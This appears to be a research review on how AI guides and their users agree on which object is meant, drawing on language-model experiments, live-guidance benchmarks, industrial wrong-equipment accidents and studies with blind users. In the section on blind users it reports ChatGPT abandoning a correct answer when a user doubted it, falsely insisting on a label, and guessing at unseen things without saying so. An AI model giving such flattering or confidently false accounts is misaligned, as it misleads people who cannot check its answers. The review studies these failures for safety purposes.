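Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". Their results show that this version was a poor partner in this setup, but the broader conclusion is harder to defend, partly because they had turned off the model's reasoning. They also ran a few games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on.

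| Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (the main experiment) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Low | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| High | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

A pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets correct has almost no room to improve, so the lack of steady improvement in accuracy that Zeng and colleagues point out in these games is weak evidence about common ground. The more important result is that the steep decline disappeared. The evidence for this is limited, since each setting had at most two games, a single basket is worth 8.3 percentage points in one game, and there was no human partner. The pairs still used between 1,100 and 1,800 words in the last round, so reasoning did not make the model concise.

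The instructions may have caused part of the trouble. They told GPT-5.2 that the feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", but the targets were the same baskets in a new order. If GPT-5.2 took this literally, it had no reason to reuse a name. The instructions also told the director to encourage the matcher to confirm each placement, which may explain some of the needless confirmations. Accuracy still fell from 100 to 75 percent in a run with simpler instructions, but Zeng and colleagues don't mention removing the sentence about different baskets.

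*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures. Unlike a human director, the model therefore could not remember what "the darker one" in the chat had looked like.

This follow-up kept the earlier pictures available and tested GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5 in 40 five-round sessions, each played by two copies of the same model. Half the sessions used general advice to be concise but informative, and the other half used explicit orders to shorten descriptions over time. Accuracy stayed high in all 40 sessions. Since the researchers had also corrected their software and changed how the matcher saw its choices, we can't tell which change prevented the decline.

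The models did not shorten their descriptions much without explicit orders. With general advice, GPT-5.5 pairs used an average of 710 words per round. Explicit orders cut this by about three-quarters, and by the last round GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in 33 words. It used names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and 97.5 percent of the baskets ended up in the right place. GPT-5.2 fell to 92.5 percent under the same orders. In some weaker sessions, the pair settled on a name like "dark round basket" that fitted more than one basket. At a fuse box, "the kitchen switch" would be a similarly short and stable name that could fit more than one switch.

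So accuracy does not always decline with these models, but GPT-5.5 still failed to adapt without being told. It is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and the follow-up had no human partners. A person working with a current model may get much better results than the 17 matchers did with GPT-5.2.

### Agreeing with a copy and agreeing with a person

Two copies of a model tend to describe an object the same way from the start, an advantage that a guide and a worker lack. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangram figures five times each, taking turns as director. Matchers could not ask questions, but both players saw whether each choice was right. GPT-5 was set to low reasoning.

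| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% |

The two copies of the model learned from their shared history, which counts against the idea that these models can't do so at all. But their messages barely got shorter, going from 58 words to 56, while people's went from 20 to 6. Models had difficulty when they had to agree with a person. People mostly compared the figures to things, such as a dancer, while GPT-5 mostly described their geometry.

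Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its messages, as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, and its partners chose correctly slightly more often, but still much less often than people with human partners. People also repeated more of a description if it had worked last time, which GPT-5, under its original instructions, didn't do reliably when directing a person. A guide that doesn't do this reliably may discard a name the worker understood and keep one that failed.

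Wang and colleagues looked for agreement between copies of GPT-5 with reasoning set to high. The copies succeeded in 95 percent of rounds and reused each other's words heavily. To see whether this came from working together, the researchers compared descriptions of the same piece by players who had never been paired. The copies' wording was just as similar, but people's wording was less alike. The copies seem to have succeeded because they describe things alike, using about 57 words per message compared with 7 for people. That similarity won't help a guide whose worker has different words for the same switch.

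Agreement can also be misleading. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* used a game in which two players each have three photographs and must work out by chat which ones they share. Over three rounds, human pairs scored 16.6 points out of 18 and pairs of GPT-4.1 copies scored 15.0, but GPT-4.1 tended to copy its partner's stated answers. When the correct answers for both players happened to be identical, its pairs gained 1.1 points in a round worth six, while human pairs gained less than 0.1. Telling the model not to reveal its answers early cut the gain to about 0.3. These are older models, but the test is still useful for a guide. If the worker confidently says they have the right switch, a guide that copies its partner will agree even if the worker is wrong.

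### Training a model to settle on a name

Training can make models shorten their descriptions without being told to. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something in full and later refers to it more briefly. They trained two small open models to prefer the full form for the first mention and the short form for later ones. Training on the first mention matters for a guide because a model trained only to be brief might use shorthand before the worker knew what it meant.

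The models played a word game in which the speaker had to describe an everyday item, such as a dustpan, without naming it. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages became 26 percent shorter and Llama's 14 percent shorter, while accuracy improved. By the end, people still used about half as many characters as Gemma. The listener in the models' games was another AI model, so the results don't show how well a person would follow their messages.

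In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma with human listeners. They had it play thousands of practice turns with a simulated listener and trained it toward the shortest description that worked. In games with four photographs, its messages to people became 41 percent shorter and people's success rose by about 15 percent. By the fourth mention of a photograph, people responded in about half the time.

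Training for success alone made the messages longer, but human listeners were most accurate with that version. When the training was for brevity alone, a simulated listener did little better than guessing. A guide's developer should therefore let it shorten a name only while the name still rules out every object that would be dangerous to mistake for the intended one.

A guide needs to be able to repair a failed reference more than it needs to be brief, but none of this training teaches a model to do so. Listeners in both studies could only choose, not reply, and Hua and colleagues leave to future work the case where a speaker returns to a longer description because the listener is confused.

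### Keeping track of names outside the model

If the guide's software keeps a record of each switch for checking, the same record can hold the name the worker understood and the object's current state. When the worker closes a valve and the guide has confirmed it, the software changes "open" to "closed" and blocks any description that relied on the old state. A separate list of steps would also address GPT-5.2's tendency to lose its place, because the software would give the model the next object.

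The recorded name should be in the worker's own words if they fit only one object. Zeng and colleagues note in their follow-up that, in the block puzzle with GPT-4.1, people took up the model's words more readily than the model took up theirs. A worker may therefore adopt a poor name from the guide without complaint. If the worker calls the kitchen switch "the little six" but that name also fits the bathroom switch, the guide should change it to "the little kitchen six" after checking that no other kitchen switch has a 6.

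If the worker hesitates or reads out an unexpected number, the software should drop the short name and have the guide use the full description again. After two failed attempts, further description is unlikely to help, so the guide can ask for a close-up photograph and tell the worker to keep their hands off the switches until it has checked the image.

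## Watching the action and speaking in time

Even after the guide and the worker have agreed on "the ceiling switch", the worker's hand may land on the switch beside it. If the camera is live, the guide has one last chance to prevent the error, after the worker starts to reach and before the switch moves. In that time it has to see which object the hand is heading for, compare it with the one the current step calls for, decide to speak, and say enough for the worker to stop.

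A remote instructor has little time to correct someone who reaches for the wrong object. In one recorded kitchen session, a person who needed a knife began to pick up a fork while the instructor watched through the person's head camera. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) timed the correction from the video.

| Seconds since the first sign of the mistake | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person starts to pick up the wrong utensil |
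| 1.6 | The picture clearly shows a fork |
| 2.2 | The instructor starts to say "You should use the knife instead of the fork" |
| 4.2 | The person starts to reach for the knife |
| 6.7 | The instructor finishes the sentence |

The instructor reacted about half a second after the fork became recognisable, and the person changed course two seconds later. At a fuse box, two seconds is too long, because a finger already on a switch can turn it off in a fraction of that time. The guide should say "stop" first and explain afterwards. If a mistake would be dangerous, the guide should have the worker hold a finger beside the switch until they hear a yes, instead of relying on a warning to arrive in time.

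AI systems add delays of their own. *AROMA* (2025) tested a cooking assistant with eight blind or low-vision people, one of whom complained that the assistant had confirmed a step five seconds after they did it. A warning that late would have come after the whole exchange about the fork. The test left out heat and sharp knives for safety.

### When a human instructor speaks

Zhao and colleagues built their test from nearly 14 hours of recordings in which a remote instructor watched a worker's camera feed and gave spoken help. They took 43 sessions from WTaG, where people made coffee, mug cakes and pinwheels, and 72 from HoloAssist, where experts guided novices through manual tasks. The WTaG workers had seen the recipe beforehand and often continued without help. Only 13 percent of the steps they completed required the instructor to speak, compared with 66 percent in HoloAssist. An assistant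 that announces the next step as soon as the last one ends would therefore suit the HoloAssist novices much better than the WTaG cooks.

The researchers called an instructor's remark necessary if the worker would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information. They called remarks such as "Nice" optional. They also marked the window of time in which each remark would have been useful. For unprompted help, the window opens at the first sign that the worker may need it and closes when the help would no longer be useful, for example because the worker has finished the action. For an answer, the window opens when the worker stops speaking.

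An AI system earns credit for necessary help only if it gives essentially the same guidance as the instructor and starts speaking within the window. For unprompted help, the credit is highest, at 1, when there is enough evidence to be sure that the worker needs help. Starting earlier or later earns less:

- Early: 1 − 0.7*e*², where *e* rises from 0 at the moment of sufficient evidence to 1 at the first sign.
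- Late: √cos(90° × *d*), where *d* rises from 0 at the moment of sufficient evidence to 1 when the window closes.

In the fork example, the instructor scores 0.98. An assistant that gave the same correction two seconds after the fork became recognisable would score 0.57, and one that took three seconds would score zero.

To choose this curve, three of the researchers rated how well each of 79 remarks would have fitted at six moments. The curve matched their ratings better than a straight line did. Their windows also did better than an older rule, which accepted anything from six seconds before the human spoke to three seconds after. The improvement came from answers to questions, and the two did about equally well for unprompted help.

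The windows are not safety deadlines. The fork's window closed because the correction worked and the person reached for the knife. If the instructor had said nothing, a warning might have stayed useful for longer. A test for fuse boxes would instead need to set its limit at the last moment when a warning could still stop the person from flipping the switch.

### How the AI systems did

Zhao and colleagues played the recordings in real time to five AI systems that had the task instructions in writing and spoke aloud. They included Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, from September 2026, and FLUID-Agent, which the researchers built around an open Qwen model. The table shows the average credit for giving necessary help without being asked.

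| Who was guiding | WTaG | HoloAssist |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLM-online | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| ProAssist | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| FLUID-Agent | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Human instructors | 0.921 | 0.881 |

FLUID-Agent did better when the worker asked a question, scoring 0.209 on WTaG but only 0.055 on HoloAssist. All the systems did poorly when the worker had made an error or was stuck. The researchers labelled whether each correction concerned an object, an amount or a method, but their scores don't separate wrong objects from other errors.

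The human scores are inflated because the instructors' own remarks define the right answers. A second instructor watching the same session would probably speak at some different moments and give some different advice, and so score below 0.88, though the study didn't measure how far below. An AI system also gets no credit for sensible advice that differs from the instructor's. This way of scoring probably explains part of the gap between the human and AI scores, but it seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

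The people in the recordings also could not react to the AI. The worker had already heard the human's corrections, and each system's record of the conversation contained the human's words instead of its own. This let the researchers judge each decision separately, but a system's instructions could not lead the worker to the wrong object or stop them from choosing it.

Some newer work uses more than recordings. Columbia University's *Pro²Assist* announcement describes a study in which 20 people used an assistant that follows their progress and offers help unasked, but gives no figure for how many mistakes the assistant prevented. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), an assistant guides a simulated user in a virtual world, and the test can make that user commit an error while believing the action is correct. A designer could use the same method to simulate a worker who confidently puts a finger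 on the socket switch.

### Telling the models when to speak

An assistant might fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't see it, or because it sees it but doesn't speak. To investigate, Zhao and colleagues gave two of the systems increasing amounts of help on the WTaG recordings. They first made each system speak whenever the worker needed guidance and stay silent otherwise. They then also told it what kind of event it was responding to, such as an error, and finally added a sentence describing what the worker was doing, where they had one. They never supplied the advice itself.

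| What the system received | JoyAI | Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| A command to speak at the right moment | 0.127 | 0.259 |
| The command and the kind of event | 0.119 | 0.273 |
| The command, the kind of event and a description | 0.178 | 0.354 |

With the command alone, Gemini's score for unprompted help quadrupled. Deciding when to speak is therefore a large part of the problem, but the gain doesn't measure timing alone, because the command also signals that something needs attention, which may help the system notice a fork it had overlooked. JoyAI also received different general instructions and, when the worker had spoken, a corrected transcript.

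The description gives a better idea of how much perception matters, because it supplies in words what the system should have seen. Adding it raised Gemini's score by about 0.08 and JoyAI's by 0.06, but Gemini still reached only 0.354. Gemini may have misunderstood the task, given advice that differed from the instructor's, or started too late, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

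At a fuse box, ordinary software could provide some of the same help. A hand tracker could report which switch a finger is near. If it isn't the switch recorded for the current step, the software could say "stop" at once and leave the explanation to the model. None of these studies tested this, and it would fail whenever the tracker confused two neighbouring switches.

### The price of constant talk

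An assistant could speak constantly to avoid missing the right moment. Zhao and colleagues compared FLUID-Agent, which speaks unprompted only when it has specific evidence that the worker needs help, with a version that decided every two seconds whether to speak.

| Measure | WTaG, selective | WTaG, constant | HoloAssist, selective | HoloAssist, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for correct, timely help | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.171 |
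| Unprompted remarks per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 16.9 |
| Remarks that were correct and in time | 7.2% | 2.0% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Remarks repeated word for word | 9.5% | 61.9% | 8.9% | 68.4% |
| Worker's speech that the system talked over | 21% | 75% | 15% | 80% |

The constant version earned more than twice the credit because that score doesn't penalize useless remarks. On WTaG, it made about 0.3 useful remarks per minute and 14.5 others. The selective version made 0.1 useful remarks per minute and 1.2 others. The human instructors spoke about three times a minute in WTaG and eight times in HoloAssist, including their answers to questions.

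Talking over the worker is particularly harmful when the worker and the assistant are trying to agree on which object is meant. A worker who starts to ask "do you mean the one with the 32?" may give up if the assistant keeps talking. The recordings can't show this, because the workers in them carried on regardless.

Unnecessary remarks take up a few seconds, and they can also make workers miss important ones. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) cites earlier research in which false or repeated alerts made people less likely to act on the next one. After fifteen remarks in a minute, a worker may not notice that the sixteenth is "stop". But the selective version isn't good enough either, because it missed nearly all the moments when workers needed help.

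### Cooking tests and a timer that sees nothing

Other researchers have tested live guidance in the kitchen. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?*, Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues (2025) added timed instructions and mistake alerts to videos of people cooking. They also built LiveMamba, a model that responds while the video is playing. In *Streaming Interventions*, Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench, a harder test of whether a model corrects a mistake as soon as it becomes apparent. Leading video models did badly on it. The researchers blamed a shortage of training videos that show mistakes with well-timed corrections, so they made artificial examples from ordinary cooking videos. Training on these helped small models most.

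Chen found that a timer could beat the published results on Ego-MC-Bench. The timer raised an alert 25 seconds into every step, without using the video, and achieved an F1 score of 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. F1 combines the share of alerts that match a real mistake with the share of mistakes that receive an alert. The timer did well because an alert counts if it comes within 15 seconds before or after a mistake's marked time, even if it names the wrong mistake.

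Fifteen seconds is far too loose a margin for stopping someone who is reaching for the wrong switch. In the part of the 2025 cooking data that Chen examined, 91 percent of the mistake alerts also come exactly at the end of the step, when a worker at a fuse box would already have turned off the wrong switch. In Ego-MC-Bench only 4 percent do, because a human coach spoke while the person was still working.

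Chen then trained a small Qwen model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally far into two different steps. The right answer was yes at one moment and no at the other, so the model could not tell them apart by counting seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, the share of correctly performed steps that the model confirmed in time rose from 14 to 59 percent. On the 2025 data, its confirmation rate fell from 41 to 13 percent when Chen swapped in a different video, so it was using the picture.

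The trained model was much better at recognising a finished step than at catching a mistake. It caught only 18 percent of the mistakes in Ego-MC-Bench. When Chen read 25 of its well-timed alerts, 13 named a different mistake from the one the person had made. An alert like that could still make a worker pause, but it could also lead them to move a switch that was already in the right position.

### When the mistake is the wrong tool

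Evaluations rarely score wrong-object mistakes separately. In *Plan, Watch, Recover*, Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recorded people in smart glasses following scripts, some of which told them to skip a step or use the wrong tool. The published results combine all these mistakes, and the table shows how often each system spoke up when a scripted mistake called for it.

| System | Without a plan of the task | With a plan written by an AI model |
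|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 with the researchers' training | Not tested | 78.7% |

Without a plan, GPT-5.2 caught almost everything because it interrupted almost constantly. All three untrained models spoke less when they had a plan, perhaps because it repeatedly showed the current step as in progress. A guide with a good list of steps may therefore be less likely to notice when the worker departs from the list. Newer models have since replaced all three and may handle plans better.

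With a correct plan, the trained system's detection rate rose to 99.6 percent, but one published example casts doubt on what that figure means. A person adjusting a skateboard picks up a household wrench instead of a skate tool. The plan lists this mistake as the current step, and the reference answer tells the person to make it. The trained system gives the same bad advice. When GPT-5.2 later tells the person to use a skate tool or a suitable socket wrench, the test counts this as an unnecessary interruption. If many of the correct plans contained the scripted mistakes, few mistakes were left for the system to detect on its own.

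In a more convincing example, a person tightening a tap handle used a screwdriver that didn't fit, and the trained system told them to swap it for one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 instead moved on to the next step. This is worse than silence, because it implies to the worker that the wrong object is right. The same problem occurs in *GuideMe* (2026), where a cook making a mug pizza needed a reminder to use a clean, dry spoon for the salt. Two of the six models said nothing, and the other four went on to another ingredient.

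Models can confuse objects even when they have no deadline. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) tests them with questions about mistakes in videos of tasks. In one example, a person had used switch S1 by mistake, but Qwen3-VL-8B described a wiring fault involving switch S2. In another, Video-LLaVA's answer was that the person had fitted a wheel instead of a track, but the person had used the correct part. These two examples don't show how often such errors happen.

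Better data on people picking up the wrong object is becoming available. *Mistake Attribution* (2025) identifies which part of an instruction a person got wrong, so it can distinguish a wrong object from a wrong action. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) describes how researchers produced hundreds of thousands of examples by pairing an instruction such as "pick up hammer" with a video of someone picking up a bolt. Each example also marks the point of no return in the action. But the person in the video meant to pick up the bolt, so they don't hesitate or search as a confused worker might.

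*DIVE* (2026) marks the earliest moment a mistake becomes visible. If a tester marked both that moment and the point of no return in the same recordings, they could measure how often the worker hears "stop" between the two, and could count wrong switches separately from other errors.

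## How a mistaken object leads to an unsafe action

If no warning comes in time, the worker at the fuse box turns off the switch for the sockets, and the wires in the ceiling stay live. Several small steps lead to this, and none looks dangerous.

1. The guide asks for "the kitchen switch", which fits two switches.
2. The worker notices one of them and puts a finger on it.
3. The worker says "okay", and the guide takes this as agreement.
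4. The worker turns the switch off.
5. The guide assumes that the lighting circuit is dead and tells the worker to unscrew the light fitting.

The worker gets the shock only after step 5, in which they handle the right object exactly as the guide asked. The guide could have prevented this earlier, for example by asking for the number at step 3. Preventing it is harder after step 4, because the guide then assumes the right switch is off and plans everything else accordingly.

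### Three errors with the same result

A worker can end up touching a live wire for other reasons too, and a check on the object doesn't catch all of them.

| Error | Example at the fuse box | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A right instruction carried out on the wrong object | The guide means the switch with the 6, and the worker turns off the one with the 32 | The worker reads out the number |
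| A wrong instruction | The guide picks the right switch but says the wires are safe to touch without testing them | Someone who knows the procedure |
| An object the guide has misidentified | The guide misreads the water heater's 16 as a 6 and sends the worker to that switch | The worker reads out the number, provided that the guide hasn't already said "6" |

The AI Incident Database has a case of the second kind. A customer in Queensland asked the chatbot of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot gave six steps for the job, which only a licensed electrician may legally do in Queensland. The customer had the right cord, so asking which object was meant would not have prevented the mistake. Medical advice can go wrong in the same way. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study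 in which chatbots treated 52 percent of emergency cases as less serious than they were, sometimes after correctly identifying the condition.

The accidents that best document the first kind of error happened to employees in chemical plants and nuclear power stations. These employees had no remote guide, and no AI was involved.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

On April 23, 2004, an explosion at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. The factory made PVC from vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the most likely course of events from the wreckage and interviews. The operator who made the mistake died, so nobody could ask him which reactor he thought he was at.

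A worker was cleaning reactor D306, and his next task was to go to the floor below and drain the cleaning water. He probably went to reactor D310 instead, which was running and held hot vinyl chloride under pressure. The reactors stood in groups of four, and D306 and D310 had the same position in their groups. Both reactors and their control panels had number labels.

The bottom valve on D310 wouldn't open. A safety interlock held it shut whenever the pressure was above 10 pounds per square inch, and the pressure was about 70. The valve would have opened on a reactor that held only water, so the closed valve was evidence that he was at the wrong reactor. But the operator probably believed that he was at D306, and seems to have concluded that the valve was broken. He connected an emergency air hose that opened it regardless of the pressure. The previous owner had added this bypass so that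 operators could relieve an overheating reactor by connecting it to an empty one. The rules required a supervisor's permission to use it, and according to the supervisor, the operator didn't ask.

About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. Operators on the upper floor saw the pressure in D310 falling and probably took the first man's mistake for an equipment failure. They stayed to vent the reactor and were still working at its controls when the cloud exploded.

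He could easily have learned that D310 was running, but only by climbing the stairs. The lower floor had no intercom, and operators didn't normally carry radios. When the company bought the factory in 2002, it had also removed the group leaders who used to help with such problems.

Operators at the company had made similar mistakes before. In June 2003, at its plant in Baton Rouge, an operator cleaning one reactor went to the one beside it, unbolted a cover and drained the reactor onto the floor. The resulting cloud dispersed without catching fire. In February 2004, at Illiopolis, an operator used the same emergency hose and emptied a running reactor by mistake. The factory retrained its operators and set a deadline of April 1 for a safer bypass, but the staff couldn't agree on a design.

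A later incident is even closer to remote guidance. By May 2005, the company's plant in Delaware City had put two locks on each reactor's bottom valve, with one key held by the cleaning operator and the other by the control room operator. One day the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the policy required, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and undid both locks. The control room operator had approved the action without seeing the reactor, as a guide does when it answers "okay" with "go ahead".

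### Thirty-five cases of the wrong equipment

Many nuclear power stations have two or more reactors, called units, and each unit has duplicate sets of safety equipment, called trains. Persinko and Ramey-Smith (1986) investigated 35 cases for the American nuclear regulator in which staff had worked on the wrong unit or train. The regulator published the study, *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*, as NUREG-1192. The team visited ten sites, interviewed staff and walked through the events, then judged what had contributed to each.

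| Contributor | Main cause | Secondary cause | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor labelling | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Lack of training or experience | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Poor procedures | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Physical stress, such as overtime or heat | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Poor communication of the task | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fixed expectations about the job | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Layout or design of the equipment | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rushing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
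| Poor drawings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Interruption | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 35 because most events had several causes. The team picked the events rather than sampling them at random, so the counts describe these cases, not wrong-object errors in general.

Some of the procedures were ambiguous in the same way as "the kitchen switch". At the McGuire station in North Carolina, a single procedure for eight inverters (devices that convert electrical current) confused the person checking the work. But poor communication contributed to only 6 of the 35 events and poor procedures to 13, so at least 16 involved neither. In those cases, people went to the wrong equipment despite adequate instructions, and a better description would probably not have stopped them.

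Labels can also be present but unhelpful. In one event at the LaSalle station in Illinois, staff never used the equipment's labels because they were unreliable. At the D. C. Cook station in Michigan, the team found equipment identified only by duct tape and marker pen. Many home fuse boxes are labelled no better, so a guide that relies on those labels risks identifying the wrong circuit.

A 1983 event at Turkey Point in Florida prompted the regulator's concern. An operator closed the steam valves for two backup pumps that were meant to stay available, instead of the valves on the other steam lines. Over the next five days, staff repeatedly checked the valves and recorded them as correct. The operator who did the checking had looked at the locks on the valves, not at their positions. The check could not have exposed the mistake because a lock looks the same on an open valve as on a closed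 one.

In four of the events, staff had misunderstood what the rules meant by independent verification. Sometimes two people did the check together, which lets the second person adopt the first one's mistake. An AI guide that only repeats the worker's words back can adopt the worker's mistake in the same way.

Such errors were not rare. *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit / Wrong Train / Wrong Component* (Black, 1987) added 28 events to an earlier count of 220, for a total of 248 from 1981 to 1986. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the matter in 1988 without new requirements. According to its *Issue 102*, most of the events in its first review had limited safety significance because they were brief or because duplicate equipment was still working, a backup that a tenant changing a light fitting does not have.

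### What carries over to an AI guide

We can't use the counts to estimate how often an AI's instructions will lead to a wrong-object error, because these employees had training, knew their equipment and mostly chose the object from their own knowledge of the plant. But their mistakes went uncaught for reasons that also apply to AI guidance. People at the wrong object explained away the signs that it was wrong, and other people's checks would have given the same result whether or not the object was the right one.

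An AI guide could make the first of these problems worse. The operator at Illiopolis had to work out for himself how to get past the stuck valve, but an AI guide could suggest a way. If the worker at the pump in the boiler room says that the valve won't turn, a helpful guide may suggest a longer wrench, even though the valve may be stiff because it is the wrong one. When an object doesn't behave as expected, the guide should check which object it is before suggesting a way round the obstacle.

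### When the user can't see whether the AI is right

A sighted worker can compare what the guide says with the label on the switch. Studies with blind users show what happens without that check, which a blind person often can't make.

Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, gave ChatGPT's live video feature to eight people who were blind or had low vision. The feature did well when the object was still and clearly in view. For instance, it correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa.

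ChatGPT did much worse when a user doubted a correct answer. One woman held up two spray bottles, and it correctly said that both were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer, insisted that the label said peppermint citrus, and apologised for its first answer. A worker at the wrong switch who asks "this is the one with the 6, isn't it?" could get a yes in the same way.

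ChatGPT also guessed at what it couldn't see. When the same woman was facing a wooden door, it told her that the lift should be behind the door. She asked how it knew, and it said it had assumed so from typical building layouts. A participant in *Sighted by Default* (2025) complained that an assistant filled in what it couldn't see clearly without saying so. When ChatGPT couldn't read a label, it sometimes asked the blind user to read it. One of the eight participants said that ChatGPT's human manner gave people a "false sense of security".

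A trial of a late-2024 feature with eight people can show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. A larger study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how often. In it, 20 blind or low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o in their daily lives for two weeks. The app's first description of a photo was free of false details 92 percent of the time. But when people asked follow-up questions that could be answered from the photo, 22.2 percent of the replies contained false information. For questions about text, the figure was 34.6 percent, and the errors included wrong medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

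Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave it one of the two lowest scores in only 26 of 446 ratings. The low scores typically came when they could check the answer immediately. One person tried the car stereo button the app had described and found it was the wrong one. Another asked whether there was blue mould on some cheese and was told no, but a friend nearby could see it. Someone who swallows the wrong dose of medicine may not find out right away that the app was wrong.

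*Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the work of a guide. Seven blind people used AI apps to try to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set and repair a timer and an alarm clock. Only one person finished any task without human help, and that task was assembling the ring light, which had five parts that felt clearly different. The desk organiser had 15 parts, three of which felt alike.

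The apps rarely used one name consistently for a part. They called the same piece a rectangular mesh, then a shelf, then a black panel, and participants often picked up the wrong component. The apps often answered questions such as "Is this the manual override switch?" with a general description of the photo instead of a yes or no. Sixty-four percent of their replies confidently stated something false.

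When participants asked the experimenter for help, the experimenter gave them one action at a time, described how each part felt, and told them how to test that the step had worked. They then needed almost 80 percent fewer clarifications than with the apps. The experimenter knew the products and could see the table, so part of this advantage did not come from the wording. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes than the ones in the three studies, which date from 2025 or earlier, but a blind user will still have trouble spotting the mistakes that remain.

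### Why so few incidents are on record

None of these studies reports an injury, and the tasks that Padma Reddy and colleagues set posed no physical risk. There are few public records of harm from AI-guided repairs at home. Besides the Bunnings case, they include a car whose electrical fault several chatbots failed to diagnose. The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* describes that case and mentions no injury.

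Better-known cases come from health and food. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes a man who put off seeing a doctor after ChatGPT wrongly reassured him, and who turned out to have late-stage cancer. The advice was wrong, but no object was misidentified. *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant* (Rosemurgey, 2026) reports a YouTuber's story that ChatGPT had mistaken a poisonous plant for a safe one. This would be a case of a misidentified object, but the story rests on one person's account, and reports conflict on whether anybody ate the plant.

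None of these is a clear case of someone carrying out a correct instruction on the wrong object. That is weak evidence that such errors are rare, and even weaker evidence for medication, cooking or laboratory work, where the wrong doses in the diary study come closest to a near miss.

Such errors are likely to go unrecorded. Most do no harm, and a worker who turns off the wrong switch and then turns it back on has nothing to report. If somebody does get hurt, the conversation shows a correct instruction followed by "okay", but not which switch the worker touched. The accident then looks like the worker's carelessness, perhaps even to the worker.

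The nuclear industry had the same trouble even though the law required stations to report certain events. At one station, an operator made a mistake that burned out the motor of a reactor coolant pump and put the operator in great danger. The station had broken none of the technical rules that trigger a report, so it didn't have to report the mistake. Persinko and Ramey-Smith found that many stations were reluctant to discuss such events. After most of the errors they studied, managers disciplined or counselled the person involved and didn't look for the underlying cause.

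People who repair the damage may not hear that an AI was involved. For *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, AlgorithmWatch asked computer repair shops in Germany whether they had seen customers misled by chatbots. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not, but one in Munich was familiar with the problem. The developer of an AI guide would learn more by saving a picture of the object when the worker says "okay", with the worker's consent, and having someone compare a sample of these pictures with the instructions.

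### Would the worker notice?

People often catch these mistakes themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of computer help, notes that sighted users can often quickly dismiss an instruction that names a button they don't have, whereas blind users have to search the screen first. Even so, the blind participants in *Lost in Instructions* usually noticed when an app's answer belonged to a different step, and asked again.

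In these examples, people catch instructions that don't fit what is in front of them. A switch marked "kitchen" does fit, so the worker has little reason to look for a second one, and even less if the guide sounds sure. AlgorithmWatch suggests that people follow a chatbot's instructions with more confidence than instructions they find online, but calls this a largely theoretical argument. The studies of blind users show trust in false answers, but none varied how confident the assistant sounded, so they can't show that its tone caused that trust.

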